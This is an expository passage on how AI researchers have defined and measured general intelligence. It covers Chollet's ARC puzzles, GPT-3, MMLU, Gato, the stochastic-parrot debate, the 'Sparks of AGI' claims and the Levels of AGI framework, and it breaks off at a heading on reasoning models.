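Chollet did not think people are general in any absolute sense. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, for example, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He therefore tied intelligence to a chosen range of tasks, and for human-like AI he chose the range that people can learn.

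### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

Intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of V × S × D / (P + E)

V is the value someone places on the task, and S is the level of skill the learner reaches. The other three quantities compare amounts of information. Each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- P, for priors, is how much of that program's information the learner has before it starts to practise.
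- E, for experience, is how much relevant information the learner receives during practice. If the learner fails to absorb a lesson, the lesson counts again when someone repeats it, so E can exceed 1.
- D, for generalization difficulty, is how much of the program's information is missing both from the learner at the start and from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If the test holds no surprises, D is zero.

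Suppose that two learners reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, and set V and S to 1. Both start with a fifth of what they need, and practice offers another fifth. The fast learner absorbs this the first time, while the slow learner has to see it five times. A third contestant is a program whose engineers built in nearly all of the solution. These numbers are invented:

| Learner | D | P | E | D / (P + E) |
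|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pre-programmed | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

The fast learner, the slow learner and the pre-programmed contestant would all get the same mark on an exam at the end, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one. The pre-programmed contestant comes last on that measure, although it practised least, because its engineers had left it almost nothing to work out.

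Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and the same target skill level, to see which needs less practice.

Chollet measures efficiency in information, but mentions that it could also be measured in computation, time, energy or risk. A machine might do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on, and did not claim that his was the one true definition.

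### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It contains 1,000 puzzles, each showing usually about three pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker must then apply the rule to a new grid, choosing the size of the output and drawing it from scratch. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, and one wrong cell makes an answer incorrect. Chollet allowed three attempts, which later competitions cut to two.

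The puzzles involve no language and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that agents pursue goals, the ability to count to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024). Chollet wanted people and machines to have roughly the same P. To limit E, he gave each puzzle its own rule, so that practice on some would help little with others.

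He also kept 200 of the puzzles private, so neither a program nor its programmers had access to them before the test. In the 1960s, a researcher called Evans had written a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in intelligence tests. He could do this because he had seen the type of problem and worked out the method himself.

ARC is harder for people than its reputation suggests, though they long did better on it than machines. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In a larger study, *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five of the 800 public puzzles each. With three attempts per puzzle, however, participants averaged only 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. An earlier estimate of 83.8% had come from only 40 of the training puzzles. For 790 of the 800 puzzles,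 at least one participant found the solution, but about one participant in six solved none of the evaluation puzzles they tried. "Human level" on ARC could therefore mean anything from about 64% to nearly 100%, depending on whether the standard is an average recruit or the best person in a group.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles when researchers simply showed it the examples and asked for the answer. A competition that year drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a later, interactive version of the test. No entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scored above 1%. Several groups later tried newer language models on text versions of the puzzles and generally got 10% to 12% at best, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025)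 reports that between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their base language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best ARC score from any method rose only from 20% to about 34%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that progress towards AGI had stalled.

That conclusion depends on how well the test works for language models. A language model had to read each grid as a string of digits, which puts vertically neighbouring cells far apart. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a later version of GPT-3 that did very well on analogy tasks, including pattern puzzles written as text. The format may therefore explain some of the failure on ARC, though probably not all of it.

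A worse problem was that programs could solve many of the puzzles without general intelligence. The winner in 2020 scored about 20% by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that now runs the competitions, found that the 2020 teams had together solved 49% of the private competition puzzles, all by some form of this search. It accepted that such puzzles reveal little about general intelligence. Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might have shortcuts of this sort.

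Scores rose quickly after OpenAI's o3 model did well in December 2024, and the best had passed 96% by February 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). With the set nearly saturated, *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues grant that the newer systems have some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. But they think these systems, unlike people, reason well only in areas their training covered.

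### Few-shot learning

GPT-3 supported the opposing case, for breadth. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Until then, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for a new task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model reads. The text might list English words with their French translations and end with an English word that has no translation. The model predicts how the text continues, as it does with any text, and its parameters don't change.

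This worked for a surprising range of tasks. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, matching or beating models fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word in a sentence after reading a single definition. It still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another.

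GPT-3's picking up a task from a handful of examples sounds a lot like what Chollet had asked for, but the examples may only have triggered abilities it had already learned from its training text, which included hundreds of billions of words and word fragments from the web. This is almost certainly what happened with translation. Brown and colleagues asked whether the model learns new tasks from its examples or recognises ones it learned in training, and they chose terms that allowed for both.

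In Chollet's terms, much of GPT-3's apparent efficiency could come from a very large P, the prior knowledge it brings to a task. His measure counts only knowledge relevant to the task, so a critic would have to identify what in the training text helped, not just point out that the model was trained on the internet. This is easy for French vocabulary but harder for a newly invented word. The useful knowledge there is presumably a general sense of how English words work, which a person would also rely on.

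### Exams in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test that gives a single score for performance across 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an average score of 25%.

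Smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, but the largest scored 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. It could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but still get (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost", but scores rose faster than forecasters predicted. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that DeepMind's Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, a level that forecasters had recently expected between June 2022 and June 2023. Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% in March 2022, above the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

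| Test-taker | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| People recruited online, without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 43.9% |
| Gopher, December 2021 | 60% |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 67.6% |
| Experts in each subject (estimate) | 89.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues based the expert figure on the scores of 95th-percentile candidates for exams that had published them, and on educated guesses for the rest. The leading models have since saturated MMLU and the other well-known exams of the period.

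Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure what a model had learned from its training text, while Chollet designed ARC to make that text useless. GPT-3 beat untrained recruits on MMLU by nine percentage points, but it solved none of the ARC evaluation puzzles, of which similar recruits solve about 64%. Someone who judged generality by breadth could correctly cite these results to call GPT-3 the most general system anyone had built, and Chollet could correctly cite them to say that it had hardly any general intelligence.

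Later statistical work partly supports both sides. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, which found that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in benchmark scores. Models that do well on one exam therefore tend to do well on others, as people do. But Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor general achievement, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

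### Gato

DeepMind's Gato went beyond language tasks. A single neural network with about 1.2 billion parameters could play video games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Generalist Agent* that they converted all the data into sequences of numbers, including words, patches of images, button presses and the forces on the robot's joints. They then trained the network to predict the next item, as in a language model. For games and other control tasks, it learned mainly by imitating recordings of specialist programs.

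Gato was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of them. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average person at 44, so at this size, training on many kinds of tasks seems to have made the network less skilled at Atari. Gato's replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

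Reed and colleagues also tested whether training in one area helps in another, which it would not necessarily do for MIRI's Kludge AI. They left four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Broad training helped with swinging up and balancing a pole, and with a simulated assembly task. In a game about collecting apples, it helped no more than training on similar games did. In the Atari game of boxing, a network with no previous training seemed to learn better than any of the others.

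The results with the robot were more encouraging. Gato had only ever seen it stack red blocks on blue ones. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone managed 0.5%. But in early trials with unfamiliar tasks, including a demonstration in Gato's input without further training, as GPT-3's users did, made no significant difference. Reed and colleagues thought Gato's short memory was the main obstacle.

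Reed and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and suggested scaling it up could produce "a useful general-purpose agent". One of them, Nando de Freitas, went much further, writing on Twitter that AI was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, answered that nobody yet knew how to build a system as flexible and resourceful as a person. Marcus saw nothing wrong with using methods unlike human thought, but objected to the field's contempt for linguistics, psychology and philosophy. According to The Next Web, he called the faith in ever larger models "Scaling Uber Alles".

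O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought some fundamental concepts were missing. It suggests that the argument was partly about words, since a system with limited expertise in many areas might be a step towards human-level intelligence without being a step towards general intelligence. De Freitas's claim was also a prediction about larger models, and Gato was only weak evidence for it. Reed and colleagues had compared just three sizes of network. The larger ones did better on tasks from their training and adapted faster to new blocks, but these results are little evidence about tasks as unfamiliar as boxing was.

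### Can text alone teach meaning?

Gato learned from images and a robot arm as well as text, whereas GPT-3 learned only from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, a system trained only on form has no way to learn what speakers intend.

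In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages well enough to impersonate one of the speakers after cutting the cable. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

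Bender and Koller's argument is easier to test than Searle's because they predicted a failure that people could observe, whereas Searle had granted that his room gave perfect answers. In an appendix, they reported that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained purely on text could do such sums, but GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was already doing three-digit arithmetic.

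Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of that paper is about other problems, such as the energy large models use and the prejudices in their training data. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings together bits of language based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. Readers see meaning in the output because they are used to fluent text coming from people who mean something by it.

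One reply is that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is too strict. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. People talk sensibly about things they have never encountered and things that don't exist. A model could learn many of these relations between concepts from text.

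Another reply comes from an experiment with the board game Othello. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position. So a system trained only on sequences of symbols can form an internal model of what the symbols describe. Othello is a favourable case, because a list of moves fully determines the position, while ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes.

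Later results are strong evidence against the prediction that text-trained models would fail at simple reasoning. They also make "parrot" a poor description of the best models, since a system that solves nearly all of a set of hidden ARC puzzles is doing more than repeating phrases, even if its developers trained it on similar puzzles. It is harder to settle whether such a system means anything by its words, because people who accept the same results still disagree about what meaning requires. Results from the newest models don't directly test Bender and Koller's argument, which was only about systems that learn from form alone, because most of these models also learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code.

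## GPT-4 and the first claims that general intelligence had begun, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to GPT-3, in March 2023. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, had been secretly testing an early version for months. That month, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper arguing that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI. According to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, no major technology company had published such a bold claim before.

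Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994 and Gottfredson reprinted in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*. The statement defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complicated ideas, quick learning and learning from experience. According to The Decoder, they required these abilities at a human level for AGI. The list is much broader than Chollet's definition, which concerns only how efficiently a system learns, but it provides no way to measure the seven abilities or weigh them against each other.

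### Why they made up their own tasks

GPT-4 did extremely well on existing tests. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said that in mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, it had scored higher than every human user of the website that ran the interviews. He thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because interviewers take for granted some abilities that GPT-4 lacked, such as remembering what happened the day before.

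Benchmarks for AI systems had a different problem, because GPT-4 might have been trained on their questions. OpenAI had not disclosed the training text, but GPT-4 could reproduce a code that Google had hidden in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to let developers check whether a model had been trained on the collection.

Bubeck also wanted to test abilities that have no single right answer. A benchmark for writing film reviews might score a model by how closely its reviews match those people wrote, which would penalise a model that wrote better ones. So he and his colleagues invented odd tasks that they thought nobody had put online.

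### A unicorn, nine eggs and a cat

One night Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in mathematical documents. The version he had could only read and write text, but it wrote code that produced a crude but recognisable unicorn, with ovals for the body and head, rectangles for legs and a yellow triangle for a horn. According to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, his colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised a unicorn from somewhere. So the researchers deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn, which it put on the head.

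Another task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, running an older model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and putting the laptop on the eggs, then the bottle, then the nail. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer", though eggs can roll. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could not answer this sort of question about physical objects.

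GPT-4 could also use tools. When told it had access to a search engine, it ran searches for information it lacked. Researchers could make up a piece of software, describe in plain English what it did, and have GPT-4 use it to solve a problem. The invented tool could not have been in the training data, although the data presumably described many similar ones.

The fourth task tested theory of mind, the understanding that other people's beliefs may differ from one's own. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. Lee asked what everyone would think when they came back. GPT-4 answered that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat would agree with Mark, and that the box and the basket would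 think nothing, "since they are not sentient".

Lee told This American Life that he felt joy at this answer and lost sleep over it. The answer is weaker evidence than the altered unicorn, because the puzzle is well known and GPT-4 had very likely read similar puzzles with their solutions. A better test would change the story so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by having John watch through a window as Mark moves the cat.

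### Where GPT-4 failed

Bubeck's favourite example of GPT-4's failures was a puzzle based on the equation 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588. The solver has to change one digit on the left to reach a different given total. Changing the first 7 to a 9, for instance, gives 594. A person would try several digits before answering, but GPT-4 picked one more or less at random and then made further mistakes in justifying its choice.

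Bubeck's explanation was that GPT-4 writes one word at a time, continuing from everything it has written so far, so it could not sketch a plan and discard it, and it built on its early mistakes. He said it solved olympiad-level mathematics problems but made mistakes when adding two numbers. He also said it was terrible at noughts and crosses and confidently sent travellers at Seattle's airport to the wrong gate for a McDonald's.

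GPT-4 also kept nothing from one session to the next, so a user who had taught it to use an invented tool had to explain the tool again in the next session. Bubeck said that memory and lasting learning separated "lowercase" AGI from full AGI. By his own account, GPT-4 lacked at least two of the seven abilities in the definition he had chosen: planning and learning from experience. Terms such as "sparks" and "incomplete" are compatible with those gaps, but a stronger term would not be justified.

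He also said that GPT-4 could not discover anything new. He imagined a successor proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He thought such a proof, possibly one that no person could understand, might be "the real test of intelligence". But he wondered whether a proof people couldn't understand would be what they had wanted, since they also use mathematics to communicate with each other.

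### What a surprising demonstration is worth

One success is enough to refute the claim that a program trained only to predict text could never work out where a unicorn's horn goes. But Bubeck and colleagues made a broader claim, that GPT-4 was intelligent in a general way. To judge that, a reader needs to know how often it succeeded at tasks of this kind, and whether anything other than general intelligence could explain the successes.

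A hypothetical example shows why the success rate matters. Suppose a narrow model could do one in ten unusual tasks, through luck or because it had memorised something similar. If 14 researchers each tried 30 tasks, they would see about 42 successes in 420 attempts, enough for a long and impressive paper. A general model that succeeded 300 times could supply the same 42 examples. The examples alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they would not help readers tell the two models apart, but the success rates would. Bubeck and colleagues also reported failures, which gives readers a better idea of the model's range but does not give them its success rate.

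Controls also strengthen the evidence, and the best of these demonstrations had some. ChatGPT failed the same stacking puzzle badly, which showed that a language model could be fluent and still not solve it. Turning the unicorn around made it much less likely that GPT-4 was copying a drawing it had memorised. But several researchers told This American Life that proving a system intelligent would take many kinds of experiment that nobody had yet done.

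People are also easy to impress in conversation. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician on the Microsoft team, told a story about his wife, a psychologist. When a professor mentioned his work on hypercubes, she said he was "basically looking at the Johnson graph", a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. The remark happened to be right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan assumed that language models were bluffing in the same way until long mathematical conversations with GPT-4 changed his mind.

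Turing had also proposed using follow-up questions to detect parroting. But a private conversation mainly persuades the person who had it. Others would need to see the transcripts and, ideally, ask their own questions.

### The critics and the authors' answers

Outsiders had little chance to check the claims in *Sparks*. Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" because OpenAI had disclosed neither how it built GPT-4 nor what it trained it on. Without the training data, nobody could tell whether the model was solving new problems or repeating old solutions. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there were no TikZ unicorns online, but he based this on his knowledge of the web and further experiments, and could not search the training data. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Marcus that OpenAI had also begun adding users' experiments to that data. If so, a puzzle that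 was new to the model when someone first tried it might not be new in later tests.

Outsiders also could not test the same version of the model. Microsoft's researchers had used GPT-4 before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. A bad unicorn from the public version would therefore not have refuted the researchers' result, and accepting that result depended heavily on trusting them.

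Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that the paper's introduction called its approach subjective and informal. In *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender complained of a lack of construct validity, arguing that nobody had shown that a bar exam measures anything of value in a language model.

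Bender also looked up the 1994 statement, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal after *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and race that she and her co-host, Alex Hanna, consider racist. Its signatories asserted that intelligence tests are not biased against Black Americans. This is a good reason to be careful about citing the statement as neutral science, but its list of seven abilities could be reasonable even if the signatories were wrong about bias. Her complaint about construct validity is a stronger objection to the paper, because it would apply to any definition Bubeck chose.

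Bubeck and Lee did not claim to have measured anything precisely. They told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Bubeck's main defence was that the old ways of measuring no longer worked and new ones did not exist yet. He compared studying GPT-4 to staring at a waterfall to understand water. He said physicists had learned more from small experiments with pure water, and that AI researchers should run similarly small experiments.

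He described one such experiment to Microsoft Research. His group trained one neural network on systems of linear equations, and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both could solve systems with three unknowns, but only the second could solve systems with four or five. Because the difference in training is known, this comparison is better evidence than the unicorn for the idea that varied data can make a skill more general. But varied data does not always help. DeepMind's Gato was worse at Atari games than a network of the same size trained only on Atari.

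### "Already here"

Later in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, made a stronger claim with less experimental work behind it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. They did not need a secret version of GPT-4, because they were writing about the chatbots that everyone could use. Their argument has four premises:

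1. Generality is the key property of AGI. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of calculation.
2. A narrow system does a predetermined set of tasks for which engineers trained it. This remains true if the set is large.
3. The leading language models do tasks that nobody planned. They cover almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages, and in some cases images and sound, and they can follow a description of a task that is new to them.
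4. Their mistakes do not disqualify them. Removing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

They give the most weight to the ability to follow new instructions. Their example is the made-up word "equiantonyms", meaning pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A model that reads this definition can start looking for more pairs without further training. This ability separates the chatbots fairly clearly from Deep Blue, which could not play draughts by following instructions.

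The argument is weakest on how well the models did these tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that people can pose and answer it in words and measure the result. Yet they concede that the models were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, despite passing the exams. Legal advice and diagnosis are information tasks with results that people can measure. So either "competently" means something well short of professional competence, or the claim was too broad for 2023.

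Morris and colleagues made much the same reply. They agreed that generality is crucial but thought it required a certain level of performance, so a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct isn't general enough. The comparison with ENIAC doesn't answer this objection, because ENIAC was slow but its users could still get correct answers from it, while a chatbot that invents court cases gives its users false ones.

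### Why people were reluctant

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest four reasons why most commentators would not say that AGI had arrived. One is healthy scepticism about tests, which they largely share. Developers can tune a model to a particular exam, and fluent prose makes people assume there is intelligence behind it.

Another reason for doubting that general intelligence had begun is commitment to a rival theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought language models had "ineradicable defects", and Marcus thought a robust system would need machinery for manipulating symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide such criticism into prescriptive and empirical types. A prescriptive critic says a system must work in a certain way as well as pass the test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject this because a critic who finds the test inadequate should improve it. An empirical critic predicts that a certain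 method will not work, and is proved wrong if a system using that method passes a well-constructed test.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover everyone. Chollet cares how a system acquired its skill because he thinks skill at familiar tasks is poor evidence of skill at unfamiliar ones. His claim is about evidence, and a test with truly unfamiliar tasks would satisfy him.

The third reason is a wish to keep something special for humans or for living things. Some people argue that an AGI would have to be conscious. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that nobody knows how to measure consciousness, and that finding out whether a system is conscious would not change how well it does any task.

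The last is worry about who will gain and who will lose from AGI. They think people who fear its economic effects are tempted to deny that it exists, and that everyone would do better to discuss those effects openly.

Only the worry about tests and some of the rival theories give sceptics an argument they need to answer. The other reasons are mostly guesses about the sceptics' motives, and sceptics could have bad motives and still be right. The list also leaves out a simpler reason for reluctance, that the chatbots of 2023 often got things wrong. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the essay to the overconfidence of the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently thought that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer.

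Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were more cautious than Bubeck about sudden leaps in ability. Bubeck was struck by reports that models abruptly learned to translate or explain jokes once they were large enough. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay cites research by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, which suggests that some such leaps result from how the models are scored. Suppose a model gets credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as it grows, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. This looks like a breakthrough, although its accuracy on each digit rose steadily.

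"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with its claim of "a meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. The essay may mean that the range of tasks jumped while performance rose gradually, but then the term "AGI" marks only the jump in range.

### Language and the brain

Agüera y Arcas has since made a similar claim, telling Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in September 2026, that "we got AGI when we started to have language." He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they could barely put a sentence together. He thinks people now often say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or a machine with a soul. Others also continued to argue that AGI exists, including four University of California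 San Diego scholars in Nature in 2026, as Johnson reported.

His newer argument is that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Developers train a language model on a single task, just as they do a chess engine, but predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. Someone who could reliably predict the last line of a detective story would have to work out who did it. People can also describe nearly any task in words, so they can ask such a system to do nearly any task.

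Language and reasoning seem to be separate in the human brain, so mastering one need not bring the other. Musser explains that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words yet still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

Agüera y Arcas replies that language models, unlike brains, have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. They can also call on other software where they are weak. This answers part of the objection. His argument requires that a machine cannot become very good at predicting text without learning to reason, which could be true even though the patients show that a brain can reason without language.

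Still, the patients show why fluency shouldn't be treated as a sign of reasoning. In people the two usually go together, which is why a fluent chatbot seems clever, but one can exist without the other, so researchers have to test a model's reasoning directly. Being able to ask a system for anything also doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-4 agreed to play noughts and crosses and then played terribly.

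### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the argument over whether AGI had arrived with a scale. They reviewed nine definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Consciousness and humanlike thinking are therefore not requirements.
- Count both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive tasks but not physical ones. Also require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
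- Ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score.
- Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

Several of these settle old arguments by definition. The first sets aside Searle's Chinese room argument, and the third makes Wozniak's coffee test optional. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Dropping physical tasks makes AGI easier to reach, and people who think a general machine should be able to fold laundry may feel that researchers have redefined the goal.

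The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and its percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. In 2023, Morris and colleagues placed systems on it as follows.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
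| 2. Competent | At least 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" because a general system's level depends on how it does at most tasks. They judged that the chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but were only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

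Much of the disagreement over the essay was about which part of the grid the term "AGI" should cover. People could agree on which row a chatbot belonged in and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the term for anything in the general column, which included the chatbots. Morris and colleagues thought most older definitions fitted Competent AGI better, and that OpenAI's charter, which refers to machines that outperform people at most valuable work, described Exceptional AGI.

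It also answers a question Marcus had asked about *Sparks*: if GPT-4 was an early and incomplete AGI, why wasn't a calculator? A calculator belongs in the narrow column, however well it multiplies, because it has no breadth. The drawback of this scheme is that the lowest level for a general AI system has "AGI" in its name, so a company could truthfully claim to have built a form of AGI when its system did most tasks no better than an unskilled person.

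Autonomy has a separate scale with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A search engine is a tool, a language model that summarises documents on request is a consultant, and a chess program that people train against is a collaborator. Morris and colleagues gave a fully independent personal assistant as an example of an agent, and listed it as not yet available.

The separate scale helps in assessing danger, since the same model can pose different risks as a consultant and as an agent. People might also choose not to use AI even when it is available, as when someone learns to drive in a car that doesn't drive itself.

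### Which tasks count

Morris told Scientific American that people appreciated having "a very practical, empirical definition". But she and her colleagues proposed no benchmark and did not settle which tasks to include, what share of them a system must master, or whether any are compulsory, so the levels are estimates until someone decides.

A system's level can depend heavily on how the tasks are listed. Suppose a chatbot is Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. It is Competent at two of the four tasks, which is not a majority. If the examiners replace "short essays" with letters, reviews, speeches and stories, all of which it writes equally well, it becomes Competent at five of seven tasks. A rule that required only a majority would then move it up a level. This is the problem of choosing *Q*, the weighting of the tasks, in Dhar and colleagues'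 formula.

Compulsory tasks could matter even more. Morris and colleagues describe the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, and they classify the 2023 chatbots as general. Bubeck did not call GPT-4 a full AGI because it could not learn anything lasting. An examiner who accepts learning within a single conversation would agree with Morris and colleagues, but one who requires a system to remember the lesson the next day would have to reclassify every chatbot on the list as not general, however well it wrote essays.

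## Reasoning models pass two well-known tests, 2024 to 2025

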